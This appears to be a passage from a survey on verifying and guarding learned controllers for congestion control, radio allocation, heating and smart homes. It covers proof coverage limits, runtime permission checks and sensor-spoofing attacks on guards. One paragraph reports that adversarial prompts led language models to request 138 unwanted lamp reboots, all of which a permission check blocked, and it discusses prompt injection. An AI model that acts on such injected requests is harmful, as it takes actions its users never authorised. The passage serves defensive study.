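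### How Canopy trains with proofs

Canopy, the learned controller that lost the least in Chen and colleagues' tests, uses these bounds during training. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, described it under its original name, and the later *Canopy* keeps the same approach. Like Orca's, its neural network multiplies TCP's window by a factor between one quarter and four. Yang and colleagues chose three requirements:

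- If recent delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow.
- If they have all been in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink.
- If the measured delay is wrong by up to 5%, the window must not change by more than 1%.

They trained one model on the two delay requirements and another on the requirement about errors.

A pass-or-fail result would give the network little to learn from, because it would nearly always fail at first. The verifier therefore calculates what share of the possible outputs is acceptable. If the window must not grow and the bounds allow a change between −3 and 1 packets, the share is three quarters. Training then maximises

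$$(1-\lambda)\,R + \lambda V$$

where R is Orca's ordinary reward, V is the reward from the verifier and λ is 0.25.

To evaluate the trained models, Yang and colleagues split the range of delays into 50 slices at every decision and tried to prove the requirement for each slice. Canopy met the high-delay requirement in 54–69% of slices, depending on the type of link, and the low-delay requirement in 67–75%. Orca met them in 24–44% and 14–43% of slices, respectively. For measurement errors, they fully proved the requirement for 44–70% of Canopy's decisions and fewer than 5% of Orca's. When they added random errors of up to 5%, Orca's utilisation fell by as much as 18%, and Canopy's by no more than 2%.

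Canopy is therefore much better than Orca by this measure, but many of its decisions have no complete proof. Some of these may be safe but unproven because the bounds are too wide. The proofs also do not cover every state the controller could meet, because the verifier varies only the delay and keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values just measured.

Training with the verifier was almost five times slower, at 6.2 rounds per second instead of 29.6. On links with large buffers and rapidly changing bandwidth, Canopy's utilisation was also 7.5% lower than Orca's.

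### What symbolic properties could prove

Earlier tools mostly checked a network's behaviour around inputs that an engineer had picked. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead checked symbolic properties, which cover whole ranges of inputs. Their method runs two copies of a controller π on slightly different inputs and compares the actions:

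$$f\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\big) \le d \quad \text{for every permitted } x \text{ and } s$$

Here x is the input, s is a small change to it, f measures how much the action changes, and d is the largest acceptable change in the action. One such property is that a sender should not slow down when more of its packets arrive.

Zangooei and colleagues ran each query on three verification programs, with a limit of 600 seconds per program. For Aurora, the early learned congestion controller, all three programs proved three properties when each input could vary over 70% of its range. Over the full range, two programs ran out of time and the third found violations of all three properties.

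The 70% figure makes the proofs sound broader than they are. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, and 0.7 to the power of nine is about 0.04, so the proofs cover only about 4% of the possible input combinations. If the ranges leave out extreme values, as they did in the tests of the video controller Pensieve, they also leave out the conditions an attacker would be most likely to create.

The violations can be severe. CMARS, another of the controllers, divides radio capacity among groups of users. In a lightly loaded network, changing its input measurements by at most a thousandth of their range raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29, in a model with 30 allocation levels. An attacker who could slightly influence those measurements might take most of the capacity from everyone else.

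Checking the largest version of CMARS for this kind of sensitivity took 210 queries. If every query had run to the time limit, one program would have needed 35 hours. Smaller networks are easier to check. A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters left 45% fewer queries unresolved than one with 103,000, and earned nearly the same reward in training.

A proof also applies only to the model that the verifier checked. Aurora's original network used a function that many verification programs can't handle, so Zangooei and colleagues checked a version retrained with a simpler function. Some of Pensieve's properties held at one stage of training but not after more training. A controller that keeps learning in use, such as QMA, would need a new proof after each update, unless the proof concerned the learning method itself, as Exp3's guarantee does.

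The property may also be too weak to be useful. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller that always takes the same action satisfies every property of this kind. Such a controller would be useless on a changing network.

### From one decision to many

These proofs cover one decision at a time, but a controller's decisions affect its later inputs. To check a sequence of decisions, a verifier has to link several copies of the network, which makes the problem much larger.

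Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to prove some properties of endless sequences of decisions. For example, they proved that Aurora eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent. They showed that it cannot make two decisions in a row without speeding up under these conditions, which rules out an endless run of such decisions. This proof took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually slows down in poor conditions required sequences of five decisions and took about 4.5 hours, for a network with only 48 hidden units.

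Both proofs assume that conditions stay excellent or stay poor. In a real network, conditions depend on other senders and on the controller's own rate, and an attacker can change them when it would do the most harm. Canopy does not support requirements about sequences, because these need a model of how the network responds. Yang and colleagues note that such models generally rely on strong assumptions.

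### Proofs about written rules

Engineers also use formal methods on rule-based protocols, and these sometimes reveal design flaws. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) analysed the "contracts" in congestion control, which determine how a sender's share of a link relates to the congestion it measures. They showed that the choice of contract forces trade-offs between aims such as fairness and low delay, and that many contracts lead to starvation, in which some senders get almost nothing. Such a contract will cause starvation even if programmers implement it perfectly.

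A proof about a design does not cover mistakes in the code that implements it, such as the Linux bug that left BBR waiting for a timeout. Simple configuration errors can also break home automation rules. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) describes SmartHomeSecure, a tool that finds and repairs common errors in the configuration files of Home Assistant, a home automation program.

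Without verification, there is no proof that either a rule or a neural network works correctly, but the rule is usually easier to analyse and fix.

### Permitted actions

Runtime limits use a short program to compare every action the model outputs with a fixed list or range before the device carries it out, so they don't require a proof about the model. REGUARD's guard rules are related, but they correct Sage's actions instead of blocking them.

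*Device Context Protocol* (2026) tested such limits on a smart lamp that five language models could dim, label or reboot. Adversarial prompts led the models to request 138 reboots. A permission check on each function rejected all 138, while a common type of interface without such a check let them all through. Limits on the size of a setting mattered less because the models usually corrected or refused out-of-range values themselves. The permission check works equally well against prompt injection because it ignores the text that led to the request.

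An assistant might be instructed to unlock the door only after confirming that a resident is home, but a language model can overlook an instruction. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes a system that converts such instructions into a fixed policy at installation, before any untrusted message arrives. Ordinary code then checks the policy's conditions for each request and either allows the action or records which conditions failed. Because a language model may do the conversion, the system checks that the policy is correctly formatted and still contains four basic safeguards. These checks might not catch a valid policy that does not match the original instruction's meaning.

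A command can also be out of date even though the policy permits it. *HearthNet* (2026) requires each command that changes a device to match the current state of the home as well as the policy. This would stop an assistant from opening a window based on a decision it made before the residents left. Checking every command this strictly would be tiresome for users, and *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* recommends running low-risk actions such as lighting automatically and requiring stronger confirmation for door locks.

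### A gateway that rejected almost every plan

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway, ASPO, that uses language models to choose a response to an attack. The models can propose only measures from a list of ten, such as blocking listed devices or isolating part of the network. Fixed code selects the best-scoring combination that has no conflicts and stays within limits on processing, memory, delay and energy, then puts the measures in a safe order. A language model writes a plan for carrying them out, and the gateway checks the plan before acting on it. If the plan fails, the gateway uses a simple fallback, such as limiting the traffic rate.

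Jamshidi and colleagues ran ASPO on ten Raspberry Pi computers with recorded attacks from Bot-IoT. The language models themselves ran in the cloud.

| Measurement | 500 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans rejected | 496 (99.2%) | 995 (99.5%) |
| Logged reasons for rejection | 22 | 40 |
| Median time per decision | 22.5 s | 22.8 s |
| Median estimated energy per decision | 53.0 J | 54.1 J |

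They regard the rejections as evidence that the checks work. The checks did prevent unsafe plans from running, but the gateway spent more than 20 seconds on a typical decision and then used the fallback more than 99% of the time. A gateway that always limited the traffic rate would have responded almost identically and much faster. The logged reasons account for at most 22 of the 496 rejections in the shorter test, so it is unclear why most plans failed.

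The most common logged reason was that the plan listed the measures in the wrong order. The fixed code had already calculated the right order, so the gateway could perhaps have carried out that selection without using a model to write a plan.

The design assumes an attacker who can distort the gateway's measurements, but the experiment took each attack's type directly from the dataset's labels, so it did not test how well the checks withstand false inputs. Even in theory, the checks guarantee only that the countermeasures come from the list, don't conflict and fit the limits. An attacker might still steer the gateway towards a permitted countermeasure that does nothing against the real attack.

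### A heating controller with bounds and a certificate

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule with learned controllers under the same bounds, including controllers trained with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SAC. In a simulation of eight houses in Morocco, each controller tries to keep every house between 20 and 26 °C by setting two temperatures per house every ten minutes. Heating starts below the first, which must be between 15 and 23 °C, and cooling starts above the second, which must be between 23 and 30 °C, so heating and cooling can't work against each other.

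| Controller | Energy per year | Time with any house outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

Both learned controllers beat the rule on energy and comfort, but the rule was a weak baseline. It turns the heating up only after the indoor temperature has fallen below 19.5 °C, which is already too cold. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned conventional controller would probably narrow the difference. The simulation included no attacks, so the results measure only ordinary performance.

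They also tried to prove that a PPO controller keeps every house between 20 and 26 °C. Their method starts from recorded states of the simulated building and calculates how much the next temperature could differ if the building started from a similar state that nobody recorded. This possible difference, in °C, is

$$0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997$$

The four terms cover, in order, indoor temperatures, other conditions such as occupancy, the controller's response and outside disturbances. Each term is the largest gap between recorded states multiplied by how sensitive the next temperature is to such a gap. The proof therefore holds only if every recorded next temperature is at least 0.997 °C inside the limits, which means between about 21 and 25 °C.

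Ziadi and colleagues report a safety margin of 2.003 °C. This is half the width of the comfort range (3 °C) minus 0.997 °C, so it does not mean that the houses stay 2 °C away from the limits. They report that all temperatures in the simulated year stayed between 20 and 26 °C, a weaker condition than the proof requires. The building's sensitivities are also estimates from simulated data, and a heatwave unlike any in the recordings could fall outside those estimates.

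The certificate applies to a version of PPO retrained with 99% of the reward weight on comfort, not to SAC, which achieved most of the energy savings.

### Attacks on the guard

A correct guard can still approve a harmful action if it depends on the same sensors as the learned component. Suppose the refrigerated warehouse has a guard that stops the controller from switching off the compressor above 5 °C. If someone puts an ice pack against the sensor, the reading falls to 3 °C and the guard allows the compressor to stop while the air warms. In Ziadi and colleagues' houses, a sensor that reads 5 °C too high could make the cooling run until the real temperature was 18 °C, even though the controller never chose a setting below 23 °C.

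ASPO has a similar weakness. Its fixed checks compare each plan with measurements of the available processing power and energy, but the attacker in its threat model can distort those measurements. In the warehouse, a second sensor in a different place would help if the attacker could not reach both.

An attacker may also trigger a fallback on purpose. If the houses normally used SAC but switched to the rule whenever a reading looked abnormal, an attacker who could keep producing abnormal readings would raise annual energy use by 38%, from 6,034 to 8,330 kWh, without fooling the learned controller. The fallback may have its own weaknesses. If a sender switched from Sage to BBR when conditions looked suspicious, the attacker could slow BBR by delaying acknowledgements.

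The designer could make the fallback harder to trigger by ignoring brief anomalies, but the learned component would then act on false data for longer.

Tighter limits on a controller's actions reduce what an attacker can do, but also make the controller less useful. The permitted settings in Ziadi and colleagues' houses go down to 15 °C for heating and up to 30 °C for cooling, so an attacker who controlled the output could make the houses uncomfortable without breaking any limit. Narrowing the settings to 20–23 °C for heating and 23–26 °C for cooling would prevent this if the sensors were accurate and the equipment powerful enough. But the controller could then no longer save energy by letting an empty house get colder than 20 °C in winter or warmer than 26 °C in summer.
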